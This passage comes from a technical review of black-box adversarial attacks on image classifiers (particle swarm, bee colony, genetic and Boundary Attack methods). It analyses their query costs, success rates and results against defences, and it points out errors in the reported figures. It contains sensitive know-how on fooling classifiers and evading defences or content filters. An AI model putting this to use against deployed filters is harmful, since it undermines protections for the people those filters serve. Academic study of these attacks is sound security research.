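| 100 | 0.10 | 90% | 1.72 | 2,184 |
| 100 | 0.075 | 83% | 1.30 | 2,764 |

Ten particles succeeded on only 63% of images, even with a limit three times the main test's starting limit. Most of the rise to 99.6% must therefore come from the heuristics, and the growing limit is the most likely cause. Larger swarms in the table succeeded more often, but they used several times as many queries. The designers did not give ten particles 1,618 queries, so the test cannot separate the benefit of a larger swarm from that of a longer search.

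The comparisons with earlier attacks also need care. AdversarialPSO's designers calculated from ZOO's iterations that it used 1,280,000 queries per ImageNet image, about 450 times as many as AdversarialPSO. That figure is over three times ZOO's actual maximum of 384,000. Even at 384,000, ZOO would use about 136 times as many queries as AdversarialPSO, but its perturbations were smaller, with a mean L2 size of 1.20, less than a third of AdversarialPSO's.

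AdversarialPSO's reported advantage over GenAttack is smaller. GenAttack needed 1,801 queries on MNIST, 1,360 on CIFAR-10 and 8,590 on ImageNet, where it succeeded on 74.7% of images with a budget of 30,000 queries. AdversarialPSO's designers ran GenAttack's own code and report changing only the maximum number of steps. GenAttack is a targeted attack, so if it ran as designed, its task was harder than AdversarialPSO's, whose results in the comparison are untargeted.

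The block version succeeded on 98.5% of MNIST images, 94.9% of CIFAR-10 images and 96.9% of ImageNet images. The gain on ImageNet, whose images have the most individual values, would be expected from a coarser search, but the new version also changed several other things. The designers had said the first version used substantially fewer queries than the best existing attacks, but they described the block version's query counts only as comparable to earlier work.

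### SWISS: finding the region that matters

SWISS (Swarms with Individual Search Spaces) reuses the particles but drops the attraction towards earlier best positions. The attack cuts the list of image values into consecutive chunks of random length and gives one to each particle. Each particle pushes its chunk to the extremes of the permitted range and checks whether the classifier errs. SWISS keeps the chunks that produced an error, restores the rest of the image, divides the surviving values among the particles and repeats. When it can discard no more values, it shrinks the remaining changes.

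With two particles, the attack works roughly like a binary search for the part of the image the classifier depends on. It can stall if both halves contain important features, because it then keeps both. The untargeted tests used three particles. Fewer particles mean larger chunks, which cause errors sooner but leave larger perturbations. When SWISS starts with more than ten particles, it removes a tenth of them after five rounds without progress, so that features split between two chunks are more likely to end up in one.

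On MNIST, SWISS reached 100% success with a smaller mean L2 perturbation than AdversarialPSO, but it used five times as many queries. On the other two datasets, it used more queries and produced larger perturbations.

### Why targeted attacks fail more often

For the targeted test, the designers attacked each of 111 images from each small dataset once for every one of the nine wrong classes, giving 999 attacks per dataset.

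| Dataset | AdversarialPSO: success | Mean L2 | Mean queries | SWISS: success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 72.6% | 4.78 | 1,882 | 19.4% | 20,026 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.0% | 2.93 | 6,512 | 31.9% | 45,308 |

ZOO, by comparison, succeeded in 98.9% and 96.8% of targeted attacks on the same datasets. A targeted search has to raise the score of one particular class, which may be the hardest of the nine incorrect classes to reach. This affects SWISS most, because pushing a large chunk of an image to its extremes removes evidence for the correct class but seldom adds evidence for the target class.

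The settings probably also contributed to the failures. The targeted attack kept the untargeted attack's parameters, including a swarm of ten, and stopped searching after 300 rounds. With the extra trials, 300 rounds take roughly 3,900 queries, so many of the 6,512 queries on CIFAR-10 must have been used to shrink perturbations after the search succeeded. A longer search might have succeeded in some of the failed cases.

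### An earlier "swarm" attack

A few months before AdversarialPSO, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *A Black-Box Attack on Neural Networks Based on Swarm Evolutionary Algorithm*, reported 100% success on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Despite the title, their attack, BANA, is a genetic algorithm with selection, crossover and mutation, and its candidates have no velocities. It minimises

D + M · loss,

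where D is the perturbation size and the loss is the gap between the highest score and the score the attacker needs to raise. The loss falls to zero on success. M is a large constant, so the search first closes the gap and then shrinks the perturbation. With M = 1,000, for instance, a failed candidate with a gap of 0.20 and an L2 size of 3 scores 203, while a successful one with an L2 size of 8 scores only 8.

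Against convolutional networks, the type of network usual for images, BANA had these mean L2 sizes:

| Dataset | Untargeted L2 | Targeted L2 | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.90 | 7.60 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 2.33 | 100% |

Liu and colleagues do not state how many queries BANA's attacks took, but their settings imply about 20,000 for an MNIST image (a population of 100 over 200 rounds) and 40,000 for a CIFAR-10 image (200 candidates over 200 rounds). On both datasets, that is about 34 times AdversarialPSO's mean for untargeted attacks, although BANA uses many of those queries to shrink the perturbation. BANA sets no maximum perturbation size, so its 100% success rate means that every search eventually found some error, including targeted MNIST attacks with an average L2 size of 7.60. The two attacks were also tested on different networks. BANA's CIFAR-10 network classified only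 77.8% of unaltered test images correctly. The choice of network can matter a lot, since AdversarialPSO's mean L2 size fell from 1.41 on one CIFAR-10 network to 0.58 on another, a ResNet.

BANA also broke defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's softened class probabilities. Its success rate stayed at 99.8% or above, but the perturbations grew, from 2.33 to 4.18 in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues suggest that the attack's randomness may explain its success against the defence. They did not test this, and their own comparison makes it doubtful, because a white-box attack that follows exact gradients also succeeded every time against distilled networks, with smaller perturbations.

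### Swarm attacks in 2025 and 2026

No attack on image classifiers from 2025 or 2026 appears to use standard PSO, so there is no newer success rate to compare with AdversarialPSO's. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares seven optimisers on this task, but not PSO. The most similar recent work is *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025). In consensus-based optimisation, particles move towards an average of the whole swarm's positions, weighted towards the better ones, and random noise keeps them exploring. Unlike standard PSO, the basic method does not store each particle's own best position.

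Standard PSO is still used for physical attacks, where the search space is smaller. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) uses it to design patches that hide pedestrians from infrared detectors, partly because PSO suits compact search spaces. Each particle encodes the shape and layout of a complete patch, and its fitness measures how far the design lowers the detector's confidence that a person is present. A few shape parameters define a far smaller space than the 268,203 values of an Inception-v3 image. Among its main untargeted tests, the first version of AdversarialPSO had its lowest success rate on Inception-v3.

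## ABCAttack: artificial bee colony search

Artificial bee colony search also starts from a set of randomly altered candidates, but they have no velocities. Each round, the algorithm tries one change to every candidate, tries more changes on the more promising ones, and replaces a candidate that has stopped improving with a new random one. Dervis Karaboga, a computer scientist at Erciyes University in Turkey, proposed the algorithm in 2005 as a general way to minimise mathematical functions. Cao, Si and colleagues (2022) adapted it to image classifiers in *ABCAttack*.

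ABCAttack is a score-based attack on the fixed-ball problem. It stops at its first success, whereas AdversarialPSO has a later stage that shrinks the perturbation.

### Food sources and bees

The algorithm's terms come from foraging. A food source is a candidate solution, and its nectar is the candidate's fitness. A bee is a single trial, in which the algorithm alters one source and evaluates the result, which takes one query in an attack. Karaboga and Basturk (2007), in *A powerful and efficient algorithm for numerical function optimization*, describe the standard version, which places the sources at random and then repeats a three-stage cycle.

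In the first stage, each source has one employed bee. For source i, the algorithm picks another source k and a single variable j at random and computes

vᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ + φ(xᵢⱼ − xₖⱼ),

where φ is a random number between −1 and 1. All the other variables keep their values. If the new candidate is at least as good as the old source, it takes the source's place. Otherwise the old source stays.

A positive φ moves the source away from its partner and a negative φ moves it closer. The algorithm chooses the direction without checking which of the two is better, so only the comparison afterwards guides the search. The distance between them scales the step, so steps are long while the sources are far apart and become shorter as they converge.

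The second stage has as many onlooker bees as employed bees. Each onlooker picks a source with probability

pᵢ = fitᵢ / Σ fitₙ

and tries the same kind of move on it. With ten onlookers, a source that holds 30% of the total fitness gets three extra trials on average, and one that holds 2% usually gets none. The formula favours large fitness values, so when the aim is to minimise a cost g, the algorithm first converts the cost into a fitness, usually 1/(1 + g).

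The third stage replaces stalled sources. The algorithm counts the consecutive failed trials on each source. Once the count passes an abandonment limit, a scout bee replaces the source with a new random one. The standard version sends out at most one scout per cycle.

Karaboga and Basturk (2008), in *On the performance of artificial bee colony (ABC) algorithm*, set the limit to the number of employed bees times the number of variables, and tested alternatives. One test used Rastrigin's function, a standard problem with many false minima and a true minimum of zero. With 50 variables, 20 bees and 100,000 evaluations, the mean result was 0.00000000000004 at that limit, 0.13 at a tenth of it, and 0.10 without scouts. The search loses useful sources if it replaces them too early and gets stuck if it never replaces them.

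The same experiment varied the colony size while holding the number of evaluations constant. The values below are mean results at the usual limit, and every function has a minimum of zero.

| Function | Variables | 20 bees | 40 bees | 100 bees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaffer | 2 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Griewank | 50 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.6 × 10⁻¹² | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Rastrigin | 50 | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.1 |
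| Rosenbrock | 50 | 6.3 | 1.1 | 46 |

The largest colony did best on functions with two variables and worst on all three functions with 50 variables. Karaboga and Basturk nevertheless recommend 50 to 100 bees, based on another test in which every colony ran for 1,000 cycles, so larger colonies also had more evaluations. An attacker needs to limit queries, so the test with equal evaluations is the relevant one, and it gives little reason to expect a large colony to help on an image with thousands of values.

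The algorithm's reputation also rests partly on test functions that suit it. Rastrigin's function is a sum of terms that each depend on one variable, so a search that changes one variable at a time can optimize each term separately. A classifier's score isn't a sum of this kind, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others.

### What ABCAttack changes

Cao and colleagues use 20 bees, ten employed and ten onlookers. They give the number of food sources as 20, but their algorithm creates only ten, so the population is ten.

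Each source starts as the original image with random noise between −αδ and αδ added to every value, where δ is the L∞ limit. In the main tests α is 0.5, so the noise is at most half of the permitted change. The standard algorithm would scatter its sources across the whole permitted range. Like GenAttack, ABCAttack clips every move to the limit.

ABCAttack minimises the true class's score in an untargeted attack and 1 minus the target class's score in a targeted one. Cao and colleagues assume that the classifier returns every score, but the untargeted attack would need only the top label and its score, because the true class remains the top class until the attack succeeds.

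The standard artificial bee colony move changes a single variable. Cao and colleagues give the formula without that restriction, and their results suggest that they dropped it. An average successful attack on Inception-v3 took 2,759 queries, which could change only about 1% of the image's values if each query changed one.

The main addition is a guided move, which starts from the best candidate found so far, b, instead of from the source itself:

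v = b + φ(xᵢ − xₖ).

Ordinary moves keep the population varied but make slow progress. Guided moves are faster and more likely to get trapped near a candidate that is merely better than its neighbours. ABCAttack mixes the two and shifts towards guided moves as the attack progresses. With ten sources, the number of ordinary moves per cycle is

N = max(9 × s/s₀ − 1, 1),

where s is the lowest true-class score so far and s₀ is the original image's score. At the start s equals s₀, which gives eight ordinary moves and two guided ones. Once the score has dropped to two ninths of its starting value, one ordinary move remains and the other nine are guided.

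In a targeted attack, s is 1 minus the target's score and can stay close to 1 for most of the search. The mixture then hardly shifts, and most moves remain ordinary. A logarithm like the one in ZOO and GenAttack would have avoided this. The slow shift may be one reason ABCAttack is weaker in targeted attacks, although Cao and colleagues didn't test this.

Here are both kinds of move for three values of one image, with δ = 0.05 and φ = 0.8. All the numbers are changes from the original image.

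| | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.020 | −0.010 | 0.015 |
| Partner | −0.010 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| Source minus partner | 0.030 | −0.030 | 0.010 |
| Step: 0.8 × difference | 0.024 | −0.024 | 0.008 |
| Ordinary move: source plus step | 0.044 | −0.034 | 0.023 |
| Best candidate so far | 0.030 | −0.040 | −0.010 |
| Guided move: best plus step | 0.054 | −0.064 | −0.002 |
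| Guided move after clipping | 0.050 | −0.050 | −0.002 |

(The ordinary formula allows a new φ for each value, but the table uses one throughout to keep the arithmetic short.) The employed bee makes only one of these moves and then queries the classifier. Suppose the source had a true-class score of 0.62. If the new image scores 0.55, it replaces the source and the failure count resets. If it scores 0.70, the source stays and the count rises by one. Even in a guided move, the new image needs only a lower true-class score than its own source, so variations on the best candidate soon replace poor sources.

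Onlookers also start from the best candidate, but they change only a random selection of values. In the formula printed in *ABCAttack*, the size of that selection is

r × d/2 + 1,

where d is the number of values in the image and r is the share of the query budget still unused. Cao and colleagues want the changes to become more local as the attack approaches success. But r measures how many queries the attack has used, which is a poor guide to how close it is to success. A CIFAR-10 attack with a budget of 10,000 starts by changing 1,537 values at a time. After 330 queries, when the average attack has succeeded, it is still changing about 1,486. The selection becomes small only in attacks that are close to running out of queries.

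Scouts replace a source with fresh noise after ten failed trials. The usual rule would set the limit at 10 × 3,072 = 30,720 for a CIFAR-10 image, but that rule applies to a search that changes one variable at a time. Early replacement also does less harm here than in the tests on Rastrigin's function, because ABCAttack stores the best candidate separately and guided moves can still start from it. The noise helps when the ten sources have become nearly identical, because every step is calculated from the differences between them, which are then close to zero.

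### The cost of a cycle

In the standard algorithm, ten employed bees and ten onlookers would use 20 queries per cycle. ABCAttack as printed uses about 11 on average, plus any for scouts. It goes through the ten sources once and makes an onlooker move on source i only if pᵢ exceeds a random number between 0 and 1. The ten probabilities add up to 1, so onlookers add an average of one query per cycle to the ten from employed bees.

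An average successful attack on CIFAR-10 takes 330 queries, of which ten go to the initial sources and the other 320 cover about 29 cycles. On Inception-v3, 2,759 queries cover about 250 cycles. Onlookers are supposed to concentrate the search on good sources, but they account for only about one query in eleven.

It is also unclear whether selection favours good sources. Cao and colleagues give the conversion 1/(1 + g) when describing the standard algorithm, but for the attack they define the fitness as the true-class score itself, for which lower is better. They then refer back to the selection formula, which favours large values. Suppose three sources have true-class scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the last being the best. If the formula uses the scores directly, the selection probabilities are 50%, 33% and 17%, which favours the worst source. With the conversion, they are 27%, 33% and 40%.

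The code may well apply the conversion without the paper mentioning it. Even then, the onlookers' preference for better sources is weak. Scores between 0 and 1 become fitness values between 0.5 and 1, so no source can be more than twice as likely to get an onlooker as another. A reversed preference would probably do little harm, since onlooker moves are rare and start from the best candidate whichever source is chosen. This preference is what most distinguishes a bee colony from other population searches, but it plays a small part in this attack.

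### Results on undefended classifiers

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Cao and colleagues used the same networks, images and target classes as the AdversarialPSO paper. For ImageNet, they drew 500 correctly classified images at random and ran only untargeted attacks. The L∞ limit was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on the other two datasets. Their mean query counts include only successful attacks. The last column below also includes failed attacks, counting each at the full query budget.

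| Attack | Budget | Success | Mean queries, successes | Mean queries, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 10,000 | 100% | 629 | 629 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 10,000 | 98.6% | 330 | 465 |
| Inception-v3, untargeted | 30,000 | 90.0% | 2,759 | 5,483 |
| MNIST, targeted | 10,000 | 94.89% | 1,695 | 2,119 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 10,000 | 82.3% | 851 | 2,470 |

Failures matter most on Inception-v3 and in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. On Inception-v3, the one attack in ten that failed would account for more than half of all the queries.

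The untargeted CIFAR-10 result is the strongest. AdversarialPSO needed 1,224 queries on the same images, although that count includes the queries used to shrink the perturbations, and AdversarialPSO's L∞ limit could grow. A second ABCAttack run, on 100 images from each class, gave a similar result of 98.3% success with 295 queries.

In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, GenAttack did better than ABCAttack in the comparison table, succeeding 98.09% of the time with a mean of 1,360 queries. ABCAttack's successes took fewer queries, but it failed on almost 18% of attempts, compared with about 2% for GenAttack. If every failure counts as 10,000 queries, GenAttack averages about 1,525 and ABCAttack 2,470. (The table doesn't give GenAttack's budget, but its failures would have to take nearly 60,000 queries each for ABCAttack to have the lower average.) Cao and colleagues don't discuss this row. On MNIST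 the two attacks are close, at 94.45% with 1,801 queries for GenAttack and 94.89% with 1,695 for ABCAttack.

The comparison with ZOO exaggerates ABCAttack's advantage on ImageNet because it repeats the inflated query count from the AdversarialPSO comparison. The result tables include no boundary methods, although Cao and colleagues describe the Boundary Attack among earlier work.

Some classes are much easier to reach than others. In untargeted attacks on 100 images of each digit, the classifier mislabeled 81 of the sixes as fives, but only 6 of the fives as sixes. Across all digits, the most common wrong label was three, and on CIFAR-10 it was "cat". In targeted attacks on MNIST, zero took the most queries to reach.

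The results also depend heavily on the network attacked. The CIFAR-10 network in the main test classified 78.91% of unaltered test images correctly. Cao and colleagues also attacked eight ResNets with accuracies between 90.6% and 92.9%, and all eight were easier to fool. Untargeted attacks succeeded 98.8% to 99.6% of the time, with means of 136 to 202 queries, and targeted attacks succeeded 90.3% to 95.8% of the time. Depth had no consistent effect, and the 110-layer networks took about as many queries as the 20-layer ones. On MNIST, targeted success varied from 80.3% on one convolutional network to 98.5% on a recurrent one. A difference of a few hundred queries between two attacks therefore means little unless both ran on the same network.

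### Larger images and larger budgets

ABCAttack searches ImageNet images at full resolution, without the coarse grids that ZOO and GenAttack use. After a reviewer asked for results at other query budgets, Cao and colleagues added a second set at 50,000 queries per image.

| Network | Input size | Success at 30,000 | Mean queries | Success at 50,000 | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 299 × 299 | 90.0% | 2,759 | 92.0% | 2,971 |
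| Inception-v3 | 224 × 224 | 98.4% | 899 | 98.4% | 899 |
| VGG-16 | 224 × 224 | 99.6% | 1,839 | 99.8% | 1,901 |
| VGG-19 | 224 × 224 | 99.0% | 1,501 | 99.6% | 1,698 |
| MobileNet | 224 × 224 | 100% | 568 | 100% | 568 |

Reducing the input size from 299 × 299 to 224 × 224, which removes 44% of the values, cut the mean number of queries on Inception-v3 by two thirds. This fits the idea that fewer dimensions make the search easier, but the smaller images may also have lowered the classifier's confidence, and Cao and colleagues didn't separate the two effects. The number of queries also depends on the classifier, since VGG-16 took more than three times as many as MobileNet on inputs of the same size.

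Raising the query budget by 20,000 increased the success rate by at most two percentage points, and a few images still had no adversarial example after 70,000 queries. If each failed image is counted as using the full budget, the mean number of queries on Inception-v3 at 299 × 299 rises from 5,483 to about 6,730.

If raising the budget from 30,000 to 50,000 queries only lets unfinished attacks continue, each additional success must have taken between 30,000 and 50,000 queries. The changes in success rate and mean query count imply an average of about 33,000 for VGG-16 and 34,000 for VGG-19, both within that range. For Inception-v3 at 299 × 299, they imply only about 12,500, which is impossible for attacks that had already failed at 30,000. Some other difference, perhaps new random starting noise, must have affected that pair of results, so it is doubtful that the larger budget produced even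 the small gain there.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their ImageNet perturbations are much larger in L2 than those of ZOO and AdversarialPSO, but they give no figure. The starting noise allows an estimate. Noise spread evenly between −0.025 and 0.025 over 268,203 values has a typical L2 size of

0.025/√3 × √268,203 ≈ 7.5,

before the search has made a single move. AdversarialPSO's mean on the same network was 3.83 and ZOO's was 1.20. An attack that begins with noise on every value and never removes any will almost always end with a large L2, even if no single value changes by more than 0.05.

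### Starting noise and colony size

Lowering α weakens the starting noise. The sources then lie closer together, so the early steps are shorter and the attack needs more of them.

| Attack | L2 at α = 0.5 | Queries at α = 0.5 | L2 at α = 0.1 | Queries at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 4.01 | 629 | 3.35 | 1,228 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 1.64 | 330 | 1.24 | 481 |
| MNIST, targeted | 4.77 | 1,695 | 4.56 | 2,066 |
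| CIFAR-10, targeted | 1.91 | 851 | 1.64 | 1,102 |

In untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the lower α setting reduces L2 by 24% but uses 46% more queries, and the success rate drops only from 98.6% to 98.4%. The tradeoff is worse on MNIST, where a 17% reduction takes almost twice as many queries. Lowering α has a limited effect on the final perturbation because the search itself adds most of it. At α = 0.1, the starting noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical L2 of only 0.16, and the final perturbation is nearly eight times as large.

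On the two small datasets, the mean number of queries fell steadily and L2 grew steadily as α rose from 0.1 to 1.0. There was no clear trend on ImageNet. The mean number of queries there was low at α = 0.3 and α = 1.0, but so were the success rates, at 83.33% and 84.67%, compared with 89.33% to 92.00% at the other settings. Cao and colleagues recognise that the lower success rates caused the lower means. These percentages can't come from 500 images, because 84.67% of 500 isn't a whole number. They fit a sample of 150, so the experiment that set α for ImageNet probably used fewer images than the main test.

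The colony-size study tested colonies of 10 to 30 bees (5 to 15 sources) and had the same problem with its averages. With α at 1.0, ten bees succeeded on 92.9% of MNIST images and 94.7% of CIFAR-10 images, and twelve bees succeeded on 99.5% and 98.5%. Success was stable from 14 bees upwards. A very small colony soon runs short of new directions because five sources give only ten different pairs to subtract from each other, compared with 45 for ten sources.

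Beyond that threshold, adding bees barely changed the number of queries. At α = 0.5, the mean number of queries was lowest with 28 bees on MNIST, 24 on CIFAR-10 and 16 on ImageNet. At α = 1.0, 12 bees gave the lowest mean on ImageNet but a success rate of only 84.67%. Larger colonies also produced slightly larger perturbations. Cao and colleagues chose 20 bees as a compromise.

The study shows that this search needs about seven sources, since it computes its steps from the differences between them. It provides no evidence about searches that keep a single candidate, such as Square Attack, which isn't in any of the tables.

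Cao and colleagues tested whether mixing ordinary and guided moves helps by running the attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with only one kind of move at a time. They report that the mixture reduced the mean number of queries by more than 300 at best and call the gain limited, but they left out the results for lack of space. They also don't say which attack the largest saving came from. 300 queries is nearly half of what an untargeted CIFAR-10 attack uses, but about 15% of what a targeted MNIST attack uses.

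### Defended classifiers

The defence tests were all untargeted. Defense-GAN replaces each input with the most similar image that a generative network can produce. Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) switches off random parts of the classifier. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how an input relates to its neighbours, which can help expose altered images. K-winners keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, and ensemble training combines several networks trained to disagree about wrong answers. The limits and results in the table are copied from Cao and colleagues' table.

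| Defence | Dataset | L∞ limit | Budget | Success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.031 | 20,000 | 62.4% | 1,066 |
| SAP | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 10,000 | 64.6% | 986 |
| SAP | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 20,000 | 67.4% | 1,491 |
| SAP | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 10,000 | 88.4% | 701 |
| JPEG and bit-depth reduction | ImageNet | 0.05 | 30,000 | 78.0% | 4,893 |
| LID | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 10,000 | 99.9% | 362 |
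| K-winners with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 10,000 | 70.4% | 937 |
| Ensemble training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 10,000 | 89.5% | 893 |
| Ensemble training | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 10,000 | 96.3% | 448 |
| Ensemble training | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 20,000 | 98.3% | 744 |

Most of the CIFAR-10 tests use a tighter limit than the main test's 0.05, and the tables have no undefended network at 0.031, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop in success comes from the defence and how much from the tighter limit. The SAP rows suggest that the limit matters a lot. Raising it to 0.05 added nearly 24 percentage points, while doubling the query budget added less than three. If failures are counted at the full budget, doubling it also raises the mean number of queries per image from about 4,180 to 7,520.

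SAP is a random defence, and Cao and colleagues don't report querying it repeatedly, as Alzantot and colleagues did when they attacked a random defence. ABCAttack may therefore have kept some candidates because of a single lucky score, and some of its successes against SAP may not repeat on a second query. The LID figure counts misclassified images, but Cao and colleagues don't report how many of them the LID measure would have flagged as suspicious.

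The text and the table report different results for ensemble training. At a limit of 0.031 and a budget of 10,000 queries, the success rate is 71.4% in the text and 89.5% in the table. The limit for the 98.3% result also differs, at 0.031 in the text and 0.05 in the table. The check on additional successes favours the table's limit. If the limit was 0.05, the rise from 96.3% to 98.3% implies about 15,000 queries per additional success, which lies between the two budgets, as it should. If it was 0.031, the mean would have dropped from 893 to 744 queries even though every additional success took more than 10,000. The check can't establish whether 71.4% or 89.5% is correct.

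The Defense-GAN row probably contains another error. Its limit of 0.031 is about a tenth of the usual limit on MNIST, and 62.4% success would be surprisingly high for such small changes. The version of the table that Cao and colleagues sent to the reviewers appears to give 0.3 for this row. For this defence they also added an L2 term to the fitness, and they compared their result with the 45% achieved by BPDA, a white-box attack that uses a smooth approximation in place of any part of a defence that has no usable gradient. They don't report the L2 size of their own adversarial examples, so it isn't clear that the two results are comparable.

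Cao and colleagues attribute ABCAttack's performance against defences to the fact that it doesn't use gradients, but their tests, like GenAttack's, don't isolate that cause. Gradient-based attacks tailored to a defence did better in at least one case. ABCAttack succeeded 70.4% of the time against the k-winners network, whose accuracy earlier researchers had reduced to 0.16% with tailored attacks. Cao and colleagues concede that their attack is generally weaker than tailored attacks, particularly against adversarially trained networks.

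## The Boundary Attack: a random walk using labels alone

GenAttack, AdversarialPSO and ABCAttack all rank their candidates by scores, so none of them can run as designed against a classifier that returns only a label. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) proposed the Boundary Attack for that case. It keeps a single altered image that the classifier already gets wrong, rather than a population, and moves it towards the original in small random steps, submitting the result each time. If the label is still wrong, the attack keeps the step; otherwise it discards the step and draws another.

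### The starting image

For an untargeted attack, Brendel and colleagues start from noise. They draw every pixel value at random between 0 and 255, and draw again if the classifier gives the noise the same label as the original image. For a targeted attack, they start from any image that the classifier assigns to the target class. That image can be correctly labelled, so an attack that must get a picture of a cat classified as "dalmatian" can start from a photograph of a dalmatian.

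Wiyatno and colleagues point out that the two versions differ only in the test that each step must pass. The attack can use any yes-or-no test, such as whether the true class is missing from the classifier's top five answers, as long as the attacker has one image that passes it.

Starting closer to the original image saves queries. By default, Foolbox, a software library that includes the reference implementation, finds a starting point by blending the original with random noise until the label changes (*Decision-based attacks*, Foolbox documentation). For targeted attacks, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, pick the image of the target class that is closest to the original. They then use a binary search between the two images to find where the label changes, which usually takes fewer than ten queries.

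This line search reaches the decision boundary, but seldom near the boundary point closest to the original. Brendel and colleagues note that searching along a random line gives perturbations orders of magnitude larger than those of gradient-based attacks. The rest of the attack is a walk along the boundary to a point closer to the original.

### One step

Write x for the original, x* for the current image and d for the L2 distance between them. A proposed step η should meet three conditions:

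- Every value of x* + η stays between 0 and 255.
- The step has length δd.
- The new distance to the original is (1 − ε)d.

Both step sizes are therefore relative to the current distance, and the steps shrink as the image approaches the original. (The paper's pseudocode defines d as the squared distance, but the second condition makes sense only with the plain one.)

Sampling from all the steps that meet these conditions is difficult, so the attack builds each proposal in stages. The example below uses three values on the 0-to-1 scale, with δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, and follows Brunner and colleagues' order of operations.

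| Stage | First value | Second value | Third value | L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current change from the original | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| Gaussian draw | 1.200 | −0.400 | 0.900 | 1.552 |
| Draw minus its part along the line to the original | 0.960 | −0.720 | 0.900 | 1.500 |
| Draw rescaled to length δd | 0.032 | −0.024 | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| Current change plus this sideways step | 0.332 | 0.376 | 0.030 | 0.502 |
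| Result projected onto the sphere | 0.330 | 0.374 | 0.030 | 0.500 |
| Result after the inward step | 0.327 | 0.370 | 0.030 | 0.495 |

The Gaussian draw gives each value an independent random number from a bell curve centred on zero, so every direction is equally likely. The sphere is centred on the original and passes through the current image, so projecting onto it keeps the distance at exactly 0.5, and only the last stage moves the image closer to the original.

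The sideways step is necessary because the current image usually lies just on the misclassified side of the boundary, and a direct move towards the original would cross it. Brunner and colleagues picture the misclassified region as a cone that narrows towards the original. A lucky sideways step moves the image deeper into the cone, which leaves room for a step towards the original.

### Why half the sideways steps should succeed

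The attack adjusts δ and ε as it runs. It first submits the image after the sideways step alone. If the label is still wrong, it takes the inward step and submits again.

If the current image lies on the boundary and the boundary is flat nearby, about half of all small sideways steps should pass, because for every sideways direction that leads into the misclassified region, the opposite direction leads out of it. If far fewer than half pass, the steps are long enough for curvature to matter, and the attack reduces δ. If about half or more pass, the boundary looks flat at that scale, and the attack increases δ to move farther per query.

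The attack adjusts ε similarly, making the inward step smaller when too few inward steps pass and larger when many do. Brendel and colleagues give no target share for ε, because the largest workable step depends on the angle at which the boundary meets the line to the original. They treat the attack as converged when ε is nearly zero.

In the version that Foolbox documents, both step sizes start at 0.01 and change by a factor of 1.5. A default run has up to 5,000 iterations of up to 25 trials each, or at most 125,000 trials.

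This rule needs enough answers to estimate the two shares. Brunner and colleagues found that the estimates were very noisy in attacks of under 15,000 queries and that the adjustments did more harm than good. They instead started with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.002, reduced both with each consecutive failure, and reset them to these values after a success or 50 failures. Their rule worked well early on but wasted queries after about 10,000, because it kept returning to steps that had become too large.

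### Why the walk is slow

If every accepted step removes 1% of the distance, shrinking the distance a hundredfold takes about 460 accepted steps (ln 100 / −ln 0.99). At 0.1% per step, it takes about 4,600. Rejected proposals also use queries. If half the sideways steps pass, and half the inward steps that follow them pass, each completed step takes six queries on average (four sideways and two inward), for totals of roughly 2,800 and 27,600 queries.

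The real share of rejections can be higher. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) counted how often label-only attacks got the original label back from a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet. The Boundary Attack got it back on 84% of queries, or 3,843 of the 4,555 it needed to reach a median L2 distance of 10. The other L2 attacks tested got it back on 51% to 54% of queries. Against a filter for prohibited images, each of these answers is a blocked upload, and enough of them may get the attacker's account suspended.

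The larger problem is that ε can't stay at 1%. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance, including the one that leads away from the boundary. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, with D = 150,528 values, a sideways step typically moves the image away from the boundary by 1/√D of the step's length, or about 1/388.

A flat boundary shows how this limits the inward step. Let m be the shortest distance from the original to the boundary, and suppose the current image lies on the boundary at distance d. Measured at right angles to the boundary, three movements matter:

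- A favourable sideways step gains about δ√(d² − m²)/√D.
- Staying on the sphere bends the path back by about δ²m/2.
- The inward step gives up another εm.

The label stays wrong only if the gain covers both losses. With the best choice of δ, the largest inward step that passes is

ε = ((d/m)² − 1) / (2D).

For the image above, this is 3.3% at d = 100m, 0.03% at d = 10m, and 0.001% at d = 2m. While d is well above m, each halving of the distance takes about four times as many steps as the one before.

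Real boundaries are curved, but the one untargeted run that Brendel and colleagues report in detail follows this pattern in its later stages. The last column gives the root-mean-square change, converted to the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

| Queries | Mean squared change | Typical change in brightness levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹ | 95 |
| 1,053 | 8.0 × 10⁻³ | 23 |
| 1,828 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 |
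| 4,513 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 |
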